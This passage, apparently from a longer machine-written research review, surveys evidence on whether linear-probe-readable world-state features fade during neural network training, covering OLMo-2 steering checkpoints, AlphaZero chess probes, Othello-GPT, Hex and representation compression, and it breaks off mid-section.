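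Alternatively, the ceiling may have come to include more than the address. The ceiling edit inserts a vector from the same list, so that vector may already contain part of the answer, such as the food itself. An ordinal vector averaged over many lists can't supply this. If OLMo-2-7B began to retrieve the answer in earlier layers, the ceiling would rise and the ordinal vector's share would fall, even if the address was as good as before. The fall would then also be partly an effect of measurement. To help decide this, one could insert vectors from a different list, which can't contain the right food, and compare their success with the ordinal vector's at block 16 at every checkpoint.

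Steering results also depend on the prompt format and the scoring rule. The base version of Gemma-3-4B answers in full sentences, so it gets only 6.7% of unedited questions right if the answer has to match the food exactly, but 92.9% if it only has to name the right food. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changing the prompt format while keeping the same weights lowered the ordinal vector's success from 72.2% to 48.0% and the ceiling from 90.3% to 66.1%. The OLMo series uses one prompt format and the more lenient scoring throughout, which rules out a change in procedure, but a model's handling of the format could still change during training.

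### The last 50 billion tokens

The ordinal vector's success and the ceiling both more than doubled between 3.9 trillion tokens and the released model. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) explain in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that OLMo-2-7B went through a short second stage, called mid-training, during this interval. Three parts of the training recipe changed at once.

The first was the data. In the main stage, more than 95% of the text came from the web. For mid-training, the developers used a mixture of 50 billion tokens, of which about 47% was filtered web text, 21% mathematics and 17% instructions with responses. The rest came from academic papers, encyclopedic text, and questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums.

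The second was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The main schedule would have lowered it gradually over 5 trillion tokens, but the developers stopped the schedule at about 4 trillion. The rate was then still around a fifth of its peak, by the schedule's formula, and they lowered it linearly to zero. Finally, they did this three times with the data in different orders and averaged the weights of the three models.

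Walsh and colleagues separated some of these effects on ordinary benchmarks. Lowering the learning rate on the old data mixture raised the average score on multiple-choice tasks from 69.6 to 74.0, but the score on tasks that require a written answer rose only from 63.2 to 64.5. With better web text, mathematics and instruction data, the scores reached 75.7 and 70.2. So the learning rate accounted for most of the gain on multiple-choice tasks, while the data accounted for most of the gain on written answers. Averaging three models added between 0.3 and 2 points on multiple choice over the best single run, across the six mixtures they tried.

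The data is a plausible cause of the recovery, because the steering test also requires a written answer and the model had just been trained on many instructions and questions that resemble the test prompts. But the model already answered 89.2% of unedited questions correctly before mid-training, and 92.4% afterwards, so it didn't need to learn the format. Benchmark scores don't measure how well an edit at block 16 works, and nobody has separated the effects of the three changes on the steering test.

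Part of that experiment needs no new training. AI2's *OLMo*, the public code repository for the model, lists the last checkpoint of the main stage, the three separate models from mid-training and their average. If each of the three reached about 33% on the steering test, averaging wouldn't explain the recovery. Separating the effect of the learning rate from that of the data would require another run that lowers the learning rate to zero while training on the old data.

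The recovery may also need no special explanation. The ceiling at block 16 rose from 27.6% to 56.8% between 105 and 210 billion tokens, during the main stage, when there was no such change of recipe. The low value at 3.9 trillion tokens could be a similar temporary dip. AI2 provides checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, so there are more than 500 between 1.7 and 3.9 trillion tokens. Testing some of them would show whether steering declined steadily or fluctuated.

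### Thresholds, seeds and floors

A curve can mislead even when the researcher measures at the right layer. One common fault is a cutoff that no longer suits the data. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, 243 probes test whether each digit is present in each row, column and 3×3 box of a Sudoku. An unsuitable cutoff made these probes seem to fail as the network worked through a puzzle.

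More of the correct answers become "yes" as the grid fills up. Each placed digit counts towards one row, one column and one box, so in a puzzle with 25 clues the correct answer is "yes" for 75 of the 243 probes at the start and for all of them at the end. The probes learned their cutoff at the start of the puzzle, so it was wrong for fuller grids.

Exact-match accuracy made this error look worse because it counts a digit as correct only if its probes are right about all 27 rows, columns and boxes at once. If each probe were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 27 would be right only about a quarter of the time. AUC avoids both problems. It is the probability that a probe scores a random true case higher than a random false one, so it doesn't depend on a cutoff. In the middle layers, AUC stayed at about 1.0.

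The same thing could happen during training if a researcher applied a frozen probe to later checkpoints and the activations had since grown or shifted. Reporting AUC alongside accuracy would reveal the problem. But once AUC reaches 1.0, it can't show whether the gap between true and false cases is shrinking.

What a probe is trained to predict can matter as much as its cutoff. In the last layer of the Sudoku network, probes trained to predict which digits could still go in a cell became much less accurate, while those trained to predict which digits a row, column or box already contained did not. A researcher who had trained only the first set might have concluded that the puzzle state fades before the output.

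Randomness in the probes caused a different kind of false pattern in Reblitz-Richardson's study of 37 early checkpoints of a smaller model, OLMo-2 1B. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of six moral concepts, such as care and fairness, and measured the average cosine between the six probe directions. The first run had no fixed random seed and was resumed in batches. Its average jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38, with spikes at every 5,000th step. With a fixed seed, the spikes disappeared, and the average rose smoothly to 0.34 at step 5,000 and then declined slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000.

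The accuracy curve was smooth in both runs. Each probe had 2,049 parameters but only 64 training examples, so many different directions could separate the examples perfectly, and the random starting weights helped determine which one the probe found. Curves based on a probe's direction are therefore more vulnerable to this fault than curves of its accuracy. Fixing the seed makes the checkpoints comparable, but the result still depends on one arbitrary choice. Repeating the analysis with several seeds would show how much that choice matters.

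Even a smooth curve of accuracy has to be read against a baseline, such as the one Garg computed from disc placement in Othello. Garg calls such a baseline the floor. The ceiling in Garg's analysis is the best possible prediction from the full input, and the distance between floor and ceiling is the headroom. A probe's score then becomes a share of the headroom:

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

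This is the same calculation as the ordinal vector's share of its ceiling, with simple cues in place of random directions.

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate, and probed for how much total information the studies provided. Garg then tested them on noisier studies. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information, but the network still extracted about the same share of what was available. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's R² went from 78% to 82% of the way between floor and ceiling.

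The floor and ceiling for an Othello board stay the same at every checkpoint if the test games are fixed, so they can't make the curve fall. They can change if researchers probe a game-playing program on its own games, because those games change as the program improves.

Even on fixed games, a fall in probe accuracy has to be judged against the floor, which is 81% for the mine/yours labels in Othello-GPT. A drop from 99% to 90% would leave the probe with less than half of the possible gain over that floor, though the drop might look minor. At 81%, there would be no evidence that the network still tracked flipped discs, even though the probe would still label four out of five squares correctly.

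## Has a world-state feature been seen to fade while the system improved?

The closest case is the chess program AlphaZero. Partway through its training, linear probes could predict two properties of a chess position well from the network's activations, but they later did so less well, and the program was still getting stronger around the time the decline began. But AlphaZero's network receives the board as input and doesn't have to infer it. Both properties are also scores from another chess program, so the network may have started to evaluate positions differently while still representing the positions themselves. Studies of Othello, Hex and simple random processes describe no comparable decline.

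### How the AlphaZero study worked

DeepMind's AlphaZero learns chess only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an expected result, and the search uses both to choose which moves to explore. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selects and the result of the game. McGrath and colleagues published a study of the network without the search in 2021, a year before Li and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT.

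The main part of the network consists of 20 blocks, which the study counts as layers. Each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, or 16,384 in total:

$$z^{l} = ReLU\left(z^{l-1} + g^{l}(z^{l-1})\right)$$

Here $g^l$ is the block's own computation, which combines information from neighbouring squares, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As in a transformer's residual stream, features can carry over from one layer to the next.

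Unlike Othello-GPT, AlphaZero's network gets the board directly, as a set of 8×8 grids that mark where each type of piece stands now and stood in the seven preceding positions. Finding the pieces in its activations would therefore prove little, so the researchers mostly probed for features that the network would have to compute from the board. Many came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. Its threats score rates attacks on pieces. Its material score adds up the values of each side's pieces, which vary with the stage of the game. Its imbalance score compares how many pieces of each type the two sides have and is higher, for example, for a side with two bishops against a bishop and a knight.

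McGrath and colleagues trained the network for one million steps. At each layer and checkpoint in their grid, they fitted a new linear probe to 100,000 positions from human games by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left(w \cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\|w\|_1 + |b|\right)$$

where $c_n$ is the feature's value in position $n$. The last term is a sparsity penalty. Since $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, the penalty pushes the probe to use only a small fraction of the 16,384 activations. The researchers then scored each probe on 30,000 other positions:

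$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here $\hat{c}_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the feature's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no features, the score is accuracy above chance.

McGrath and colleagues refitted the probes, kept the test positions fixed and scored all 20 layers separately, which avoids several faults that can make a curve fall misleadingly. They used probes on the raw input and on the untrained network as baselines, and probes for random numbers scored zero everywhere. They also repeated the analysis on a second training run with different random starting weights, and the results matched.

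### Late in training and deep in the network

McGrath and colleagues report that $r^2$ for imbalance drops in the later layers after about 100,000 steps. In the 2022 journal version, they add that Stockfish's threats score and the network's linearly readable version of it "become more and finally, less correlated" as AlphaZero gets stronger. They show the size of these declines only in colour plots.

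Other results compare layers within a well-trained network. Probe scores for threats, material and imbalance peak at an early layer and then drop sharply. At the last layer, probes can't detect imbalance at all. The table lists the two kinds of change separately and includes some features that behave differently.

| Feature | Across the layers of the trained network | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
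| Threats (Stockfish) | Peaks early, then drops | Harder to read, after an earlier rise |
| Imbalance (Stockfish) | Peaks early, unreadable at the last layer | Harder to read in later layers after about 100,000 steps |
| Material (Stockfish) | Peaks early, then drops | Unclear |
| Material difference with fixed piece values | Rises with depth | Readable only after training |
| Opponent threatens mate in one move | Rises with depth | No fall described |
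| Total score (Stockfish) | $r^2$ above 0.75 after 10 layers | Level from about 128,000 steps |

One passage in the 2021 version dates the drop in imbalance to after 100,000 steps, but another describes a decline in later layers "at all points in training". Both can be true if the later layers were always worse than the early ones and became even worse after 100,000 steps. In that case, only the additional drop is late fading.

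The entry for material is unclear because the journal version probably has a captioning error. Two panels of its main figure are captioned as Stockfish's material score, and none is captioned "imbalance", although the text refers to one. One of the two material captions dates a drop in later layers to after 100,000 steps. This is probably the imbalance drop again, so we can't safely count material as a third case of late fading.

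Imbalance faded in the later layers but stayed readable in the early ones, just as the toy grid's feature faded at layer 3 but stayed readable elsewhere. The study's text doesn't report whether imbalance became more readable in the early layers as it faded in the later ones, which would make this a case of migration as well.

AlphaZero did improve around this time. McGrath and colleagues had the version from step 128,000 play the one from step 64,000. In 1,000 games from sharp, tactical openings, the later version won 53.7% and lost 12.5%. In another 1,000 from quieter openings, it won 37.8% and lost 3.8%. They report no matches between later versions, so these results cover only about the first 28,000 steps of the decline. AlphaZero presumably continued to improve after that.

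### Used and discarded, or encoded differently

McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop with depth. Later layers may use the information in further computations and then discard it, or they may encode it in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't detect. In both cases, the feature would be an intermediate result that helps later layers without feeding directly into the choice of move or the expected result. If the same explanations apply to the change over time, the later layers would have begun to process imbalance and threats more thoroughly after about 100,000 steps. The study used only linear probes, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

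One activation in the finished network may illustrate overwriting. In the first layer, it responds to an opposing bishop on a central square. In later layers, the activation in the same place responds to an opposing pawn on that square, and finally to a knight that attacks it. A neighbouring activation responds to opposing central pawns in all 20 layers. The network seems to keep some information and replace other information, but these observations are correlations from single activations.

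At each checkpoint, McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's output, its expected result for the game, from a weighted combination of six Stockfish scores. According to the journal version, imbalance received a minimal weight at 32,000 steps, which quickly returned to roughly zero. This is consistent with the last layer not retaining imbalance, but it is also little evidence that the network ever used imbalance, which the "used and discarded" explanation requires.

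Threats are harder to explain by simple discarding, because their weight increased substantially from 32,000 steps onwards. The network computes its expected result from the last layer, so either that layer still contains whatever part of the threats score affects the result, perhaps mixed with other considerations, or the threats score only stood in for something correlated with it.

### What a sparse probe can miss

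A third possibility is that the later layers kept the features in linear form but spread them over too many activations for a sparse probe. Suppose that a feature with variance 1 is an equally weighted sum of $k$ independent activations, each with standard deviation $s$. An ordinary linear probe could read it perfectly. The penalty, however, makes the best sparse probe shrink every weight, so that it scores only

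$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\lambda^2 k}{4s^2}$$

until the score reaches zero. The largest penalty that McGrath and colleagues tried was $\lambda = 0.01$. If $s$ is 0.1, a feature spread over 10 activations would then score 0.975, one spread over 100 would score 0.75, and one spread over 300 would score 0.25. The score also falls if the activations shrink, because the probe then needs larger weights. With 100 activations, halving $s$ would lower the score from 0.75 to zero. The network would hold exactly the same information in all these cases.

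These numbers are invented, and the real effect was probably smaller. McGrath and colleagues set each probe's penalty to 0.003, 0.006 or 0.01, whichever worked best on held-out positions. With a penalty of 0.003, the feature spread over 300 activations would still score 0.93. The penalty could therefore cause a large fall in the score only if the code was very spread out or the activations were small.

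Still, the sparse probes clearly missed information about one feature. Besides Stockfish's material score, the study includes a simple material difference that counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. This difference is an exact linear function of the input grids, so a probe without a penalty could predict it perfectly from the input alone. Yet the sparse probes could predict it only after training, and they did better in deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that their probes can use only a limited part of the input or the activations.

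They also suggest that the penalty may explain why scores for threats were fairly low in general. Probes for more specific threats, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, were much more accurate. None of this shows that the penalty caused the late decline. It could have done so only if the encoding of threats or imbalance spread out, or its activations shrank, as training continued.

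Refitting the probes with weaker penalties on the same checkpoints would test this directly. Outside researchers can't do it, because DeepMind has not released the network's weights or activations. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues say that sharing them is technically infeasible.

### Stockfish's opinion of a position

The scores that faded depend on Stockfish's evaluation function as well as on facts about the board. Whether a rook attacks a knight is a fact, but the evaluation function determines how many points the attack is worth. If AlphaZero's network came to weight attacks or combinations of pieces differently, a probe for Stockfish's scores would do worse even if the network still represented the same facts about the board. The decline would then reflect a growing difference between the two evaluations rather than the fading of a world-state feature.

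McGrath and colleagues favour this explanation for imbalance. Sadler and Regan's book *Game Changer* (2019) had already suggested, based on AlphaZero's games, that the program evaluates material imbalance differently from Stockfish. The explanation also fits the difference between the two measures of material. A simple count with fixed piece values becomes easier to read in deeper layers, while Stockfish's score, which includes terms that depend on the position, becomes harder to read.

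Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, reviewed games between versions of the program before seeing the probe results. He thought the version from step 32,000 sometimes underestimated the long-term sacrifices of material that the step 64,000 version made against it. His impressions also suggest that the program learned to look beyond the piece count as it improved, although his comparison ends at 128,000 steps.

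But AlphaZero's basic piece values settled close to the conventional ones by 128,000 training steps. The researchers estimated these values by predicting the network's expected result from piece counts alone. Any disagreement must therefore be about how pieces work together or where they stand, rather than their general worth.

The errors of another probe give evidence about threats. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong, at layer 10 of the final checkpoint. In 12 of these positions, the probe's score was more favorable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Such disagreements are greatest halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish searches further ahead during exchanges, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for the coming recapture. AlphaZero doesn't, so its network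 has to account for some of what follows.

A network that got better at such anticipation would move away from Stockfish's scores in the positions with the most threats. The researchers did not check whether this happened more often at later checkpoints. But the feature for a threatened mate involves no scoring, and it remained easy to read in the last layers. If the network had been discarding threats in general, one might expect this feature to fade too, though a threatened mate matters more for the next move than most threats do.

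### What else changed around step 100,000

The learning-rate schedule is another possible cause of the decline, though McGrath and colleagues don't connect the two. They started the learning rate at 0.2 and divided it by ten after 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 steps. The first cut came at about the time imbalance began to fade in the later layers.

The link between the decline and the learning-rate cut is inferred from the training schedule and is not a finding of the study. It is plausible because a lower learning rate reduces random movement of the weights, which can let a network quickly settle into a different solution. But the dates are approximate, so a decline described as coming after about 100,000 steps could have started slightly before the cut. The second training run doesn't settle the question either if it used the same schedule. Training a new network with the first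 cut at 200,000 steps would show whether the decline also came later.

The training data changed as well. AlphaZero trains on its own recent games, while the probes used human games throughout. As the program improved, the positions it trained on may have come to resemble human ones less. Features could then become harder to read in human positions but remain readable in the program's own. Using the same human positions at every checkpoint made the checkpoints comparable, but it can't rule out this explanation. Testing the probes on a second fixed set of positions, taken from the games of a late version of AlphaZero, could rule it out.

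### Networks in which the world state stayed readable

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022), a study of the game Hex, most closely resembles the chess study. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, each trying to build a chain between two opposite edges of the board. The researchers probed every layer of an AlphaZero-style network for a 9×9 board at 21 checkpoints. As in the chess study, the network receives the board as input. The probes looked for nine known patterns, such as the bridge, in which two pieces can connect in either of two ways, so the opponent can't block both. To see how much the probes relied on simple cues, the researchers also trained control probes on boards whose cells they had shuffled in a consistent way.

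Lovering and colleagues describe probe scores that improve and then level off near the end of training. The only late decline they mention is small and concerns the board's geometry, which never changes. In the first layer, each cell has its own weight vector. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar vectors were nearly always neighbours on the board. This match later became perfect and then "deviat[ed] slightly".

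The Hex study also helps explain why some features become harder to read in deeper layers. The same pattern was easiest to read from the final layers if completing it would win the game at once, but from the middle layers if it would help only later. Lovering and colleagues suggest that immediately winning patterns may need information from more of the board, or may feed directly into the choice of move. They see a similar arrangement in the chess results of McGrath and colleagues, where check is easiest to read from higher layers and material imbalance from lower ones.

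For a state that the network has to infer, the best evidence from across training comes from simple random processes. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on sequences from two interacting processes, each with a hidden state. An ideal observer would keep a belief state for each process, the probability of every possible hidden state, and update it after each token. Using refitted linear probes, the researchers found both belief states in the last layer within the first few hundred steps. By step 50,000, the probes had an $R^2$ of at least 0.992.

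Ehrlich and colleagues also replaced one process's belief state with that from another sequence. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and producing the correct predictions for the new beliefs, so the network was using what the probes found. Some other processes were harder to steer. The study probed only the last layer at a limited number of checkpoints, so it couldn't have detected movement between layers or a brief dip. But if a network discards what it has finished using, one would expect to see fading in the last layer.

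The belief states may have stayed readable because the predictions depend on them so directly. For a single process, the probability of the next token $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_r \eta(r)\, P(x \mid r)$$

where $\eta(r)$ is the believed probability of hidden state $r$. Almost any change in the belief state changes the prediction, so the last layer can't discard much of it. Stockfish's imbalance score, by contrast, had almost no weight in AlphaZero's expected result.

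Most published probe results for Othello come from finished networks, so Othello provides less evidence about training than its prominence suggests. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) includes a training curve for behaviour but not for probe accuracy. Smaller versions of Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves about 95% of the time with one layer and over 99% of the time with more. The board probes for these networks were most accurate in deep layers. The forgetting that Li and colleagues describe in Othello-GPT happens within a game, when the network updates its representation of a square.

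In the fully trained Othello-GPT, probes can still read the board at the last layer. Cao and colleagues' linear probes, trained with mine/yours labels, classified 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% of squares correctly at layers 5, 6 and 7 (the last layer, counting from zero). The last-layer drop that Li and colleagues found with a nonlinear black/white probe is almost absent here, so at least some of that drop seems to depend on the labels or the type of probe. Garg measured 98.5% for a nonlinear probe and 98.6% for a linear one with the mine/yours labels, so the nonlinear probe has no advantage there.

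None of these studies of Othello, Hex and random processes reports a world-state feature that substantially fades late in training. For Othello, this is only weak evidence against fading until someone probes every layer at many checkpoints.

### A map that is clearest in the middle layers

In a recent language-model agent, a world-state feature dropped sharply with depth. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B found its way through small grids with walls. The prompt contained the whole grid as text, and the model chose one step at a time. The researchers took activations from the end of the prompt and trained probes to predict whether each cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

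On 11×11 grids, a nonlinear probe at layer 15 identified 75.7% of cells, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The map was blurred but roughly right, since even on the largest grids the most likely positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones. Of the three layers tested, layer 15 gave the best map. Layer 7 already contained information about the goal, and the map was less accurate at layer 23.

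The map also became less readable as the model worked on a single problem. Its accuracy fell from 75% before the model's written reasoning to 60% afterwards, while the accuracy of a separate probe for the model's next step rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the layout of the grid towards the choice of the next action. This resembles the "used and discarded" explanation for AlphaZero, but the weights didn't change, so neither drop is late fading.

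We also don't know whether the model used the map where the probes found it. Arghal and colleagues tried 456 times to change the model's chosen step by patching activations at a single layer and never succeeded, but patching all layers together always worked. The information behind the choice therefore seems to be spread over several layers, so the map could fade at layer 23 without the model losing the information it needed to choose a step.

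## Was the feature compressed or discarded?

Networks compress their activations during training, but no study has yet shown that this makes a specific world-state feature fade. The closest case is a small network that kept a good estimate of a stimulus but stopped encoding how uncertain that estimate was.

"Compression" can refer to three changes in a layer. The layer may lose all information about a feature. It may keep the information, but with the feature accounting for a smaller share of the variation in the layer's activations. Or it may keep the information in a form that a nonlinear probe can read and a linear probe can't. Any of these could explain why linear probes for material imbalance got worse in AlphaZero's later layers, but only a loss of information would mean that those layers discarded the feature.

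### Accuracy and information

The data processing inequality sets a limit on what computation can do with information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it for any function $t$ of some data $X$:

$$I(t(X); Y) \le I(X; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If an entire layer of an Othello network has lost information about the board, no later layer can recover it. But the inequality only applies to layers within the same checkpoint. Late in training, layer 3 computes its activations from the current layer 2, not from an earlier version of itself, so it may contain more or less information than it did earlier.

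A probe's predictions are computed only from the layer's activations, so they can't contain more information about the board than the layer does, but they can contain much less. Probe accuracy therefore gives only a lower bound on the information in the layer, and that bound can fall while the information stays the same.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the gap with an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could learn as much from it as from the decrypted text, but an ordinary reader learns nothing. They define the information that a limited reader can use as

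$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

where $V$ is the set of predictors the reader may choose from. The two terms are the lowest average prediction errors (measured as log loss) that any of these predictors achieves without $X$ and with it. If $V$ contains only linear predictors, this is roughly what a linear probe measures. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. That is how a linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, although the moves already determined it.

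Transformers are very unlikely to lose information completely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a decoder-only transformer, the type that GPT models use, almost surely gives different prompts different vectors at the last position. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random starting weights from a continuous distribution and a finite number of training steps. Under these assumptions, training has zero probability of reaching weights that give two prompts the same vector. They also compared 100,000 prompts in several models, making about 5 billion comparisons, and found no two with the same vector at any layer.

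If Othello-GPT meets the theorem's conditions, the vector after each move identifies every move so far, and therefore the board, at every checkpoint. But this also holds before training, when the network's top choice was usually illegal. (AlphaZero's network isn't covered, because ReLU isn't smooth and can map different inputs to the same output.)

Distinct vectors can also be very close together. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest two were only 0.001 apart. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered whole prompts from activations without error, but they used the vectors at every position and ran the model to check candidate tokens. Probing is much harder because a probe must predict the feature directly from one vector.

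Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning is Forgetting* that OLMo-2-7B first gained information about its input during pretraining and then slowly lost some of it, while the 1B version gained information but then fluctuated without compressing much. The loss in the 7B model seems to contradict this theorem, but the estimate of information is coarse. It scales every vector to the same length and spreads it across a set of random reference points, giving nearer points more weight, so distinct vectors that are close together count as nearly the same. The estimate also averages over all layers and mostly concerns the identity of the current token and up to three neighbours, so it can't show a particular feature fading at a particular layer.

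For a transformer, it makes sense to call a feature discarded only relative to the probe or other method used to read it. In practice, we can call a feature discarded from a layer if no probe of reasonable size can read it from that layer better than from an untrained network.

### A smaller signal

Suppose a layer encodes a yes-or-no feature as $+s$ or $-s$ along one direction, with both answers equally common. Everything else in the layer adds normally distributed variation with standard deviation $\sigma$ along the same direction. A probe that reads only this direction and goes by the sign makes a mistake when the other variation outweighs $s$. Its accuracy is

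$$\Phi(s/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 2\sigma$, the probe is right 97.7% of the time. If training reduces $s$ to $0.5\sigma$, accuracy falls to 69.1%, and the feature's share of the variance in this direction, $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, falls from 80% to 20%. The result would be the same if $s$ stayed constant and $\sigma$ grew fourfold, so a feature can fade without shrinking at all.

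A deterministic network has no random noise in its activations, so the variation $\sigma$ comes from other features, and a better probe may be able to subtract it. If a second direction contains the same variation without the feature, subtracting the activation along it leaves exactly $+s$ or $-s$, and the probe is always right, however small $s$ is. If the subtraction removes only three quarters of the variance, $\sigma$ halves, and accuracy rises from 69.1% to 84.1%.

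A linear probe refitted on the whole vector can learn such subtractions. A smaller signal should therefore lower the probe's accuracy only if too many features overlap, the probe has too few training examples, or a penalty keeps its weights small.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) shows why the ratio matters more than the size. Wilam followed 169 elements of Python, such as the for loop, through two trillion tokens of training of the language model OpenCoder-1.5B. None of these elements is a world state. For each one, Wilam measured the difference in average activation across 147,456 neurons between code in which a word has its grammatical role and code in which the same word appears elsewhere, such as in a comment.

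The difference, $s$ in the example, shrank over training for 148 of the 169 elements. For the for loop, it fell from 184.5 at the first checkpoint to 96.0 at the last. But the ordinary variation of the neurons, $\sigma$ in the example, usually shrank faster, so the difference grew relative to that variation for 144 elements.

Linear probes had a median accuracy of 0.998 at the first checkpoint and 0.999 at the last, but the median distance of test examples from the probe's decision boundary rose from 13.8 to 16.5 by 84 billion tokens and then fell to 14.8. (Most of these probes read the residual stream at one layer, so they don't measure exactly the same activations as the neuron comparison.)

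The model also came to depend more on the neurons that responded most strongly relative to their ordinary variation. Wilam tested this for 16 elements whose grammar fixes a later token, by setting the top 5% of neurons to zero. This raised the prediction loss by a median of 0.06 nats more than removing random neurons did at the first checkpoint, and by 0.40 nats more at the last. A smaller raw response therefore does not mean that the model has stopped using a feature.

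Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured a feature's share of the variance across a whole layer. They did so by reversing the usual probe and predicting the activations from the feature:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|h_i - \hat{h}(f_i)\|^2}{\sum_i \|h_i - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation vector for input $i$, $\hat{h}(f_i)$ is the prediction from the feature's value, and $\bar{h}$ is the average vector.

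In one experiment, a four-layer network learned to report two features of its 32 binary inputs perfectly. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The easy feature took up far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the two main directions of variation there showed almost no trace of the hard feature.

The network still used the hard feature's small signal. When Lampinen and colleagues moved the activations along the hard feature's direction, the network's answers about that feature flipped, while its answers about the easy feature stayed the same. Flipping the answers took a smaller edit for the hard feature than for the easy one. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. A feature's share of the variance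 can therefore fall because another feature has grown, without any change in how accurately the network computes either.

### A form that a linear probe cannot read

Now suppose the layer stores a feature as the parity of two directions. Each direction has the value $+1$ or $-1$, all four combinations are equally common, and the feature is "yes" when the signs match. Neither direction alone gives any clue to the answer. A linear probe trained with the usual loss ends up with weights of zero and an accuracy of 50%. (A hand-drawn line could separate one of the four combinations from the rest and get 75%, but the training loss doesn't favour it.)

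A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units. If the directions have the values $a$ and $b$, it can compute

$$ReLU(a+b) + ReLU(-a-b) = |a+b|$$

which is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they don't. Its accuracy is 100%. If a layer switched from storing the feature along one direction to storing it as a parity, a linear probe's curve would fall to chance although the layer had lost nothing.

Othello-GPT is a real example, though in a finished network rather than during training. Whether a disc is black depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on which player that is, so its colour is a parity of two simpler features. This explains why linear probes for black and white did so much worse than nonlinear ones.

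### Compression in the geometry of language models

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied how language models distribute the variation in their activations. They used checkpoints of OLMo and Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they took the final layer's vector at the last token of many texts and found the main directions of variation. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, then the effective number of directions is

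$$RankMe = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Ten directions with equal variance give a value of 10. The value falls as the variance becomes concentrated in fewer directions.

They found three phases. While the learning rate was warming up, the activations collapsed onto a few directions. The effective number of directions then grew by a factor of two to three, while the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Finally, variance concentrated in the leading directions again. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly during this compression. The middle layers went through the same phases, and OLMo-2-7B later showed further expansion and compression.

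A lower RankMe doesn't mean that any feature has become harder to read, so the drop in the late phase doesn't by itself explain late fading. Suppose ten directions each have a variance of 1, and one of them grows to 10. RankMe falls from 10 to about 5.7, but the other nine directions are unchanged, and a probe can read any of them as well as before.

Directions with little variance also mattered. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the ten highest-variance directions of Pythia-1B's activations, accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 0.838 to 0.225. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 0.849. OLMo-2-7B gave similar results. Most of the information needed for the answers was therefore available outside the highest-variance directions.

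They also looked for the cause of the phases in a simplified linear model. This model reproduced the late compression only if some tokens were much more common than others and the activation vector had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. Othello-GPT seems to meet neither condition. Its activation vectors have 512 dimensions, while its tokens are about 60 possible moves, and a game that fills the board uses each of the 60 squares once. If the simplified model's results apply to Othello-GPT, it shouldn't go through a late compression of this kind.

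Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and they didn't probe for any named feature. Their results make it plausible that some features' share of the variance shrinks late in training, but don't show that any particular feature became harder to read.

### Networks that track a hidden state

Two studies of small networks measured compression and a named state together. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained networks to predict chaotic systems, each with a state of three numbers. At each step, the network receives a mixture of these numbers spread over ten channels. This input passes through 500 recurrent units with fixed random weights, and a trained linear layer reduces their activity to ten numbers. Rajpal and Goodman treated the three main directions of variation in these ten numbers as the learned representation, $V$.

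Their measure of state-space compression compares how well $V$ predicts its own next value with how well the individual units $X^i$ predict it:

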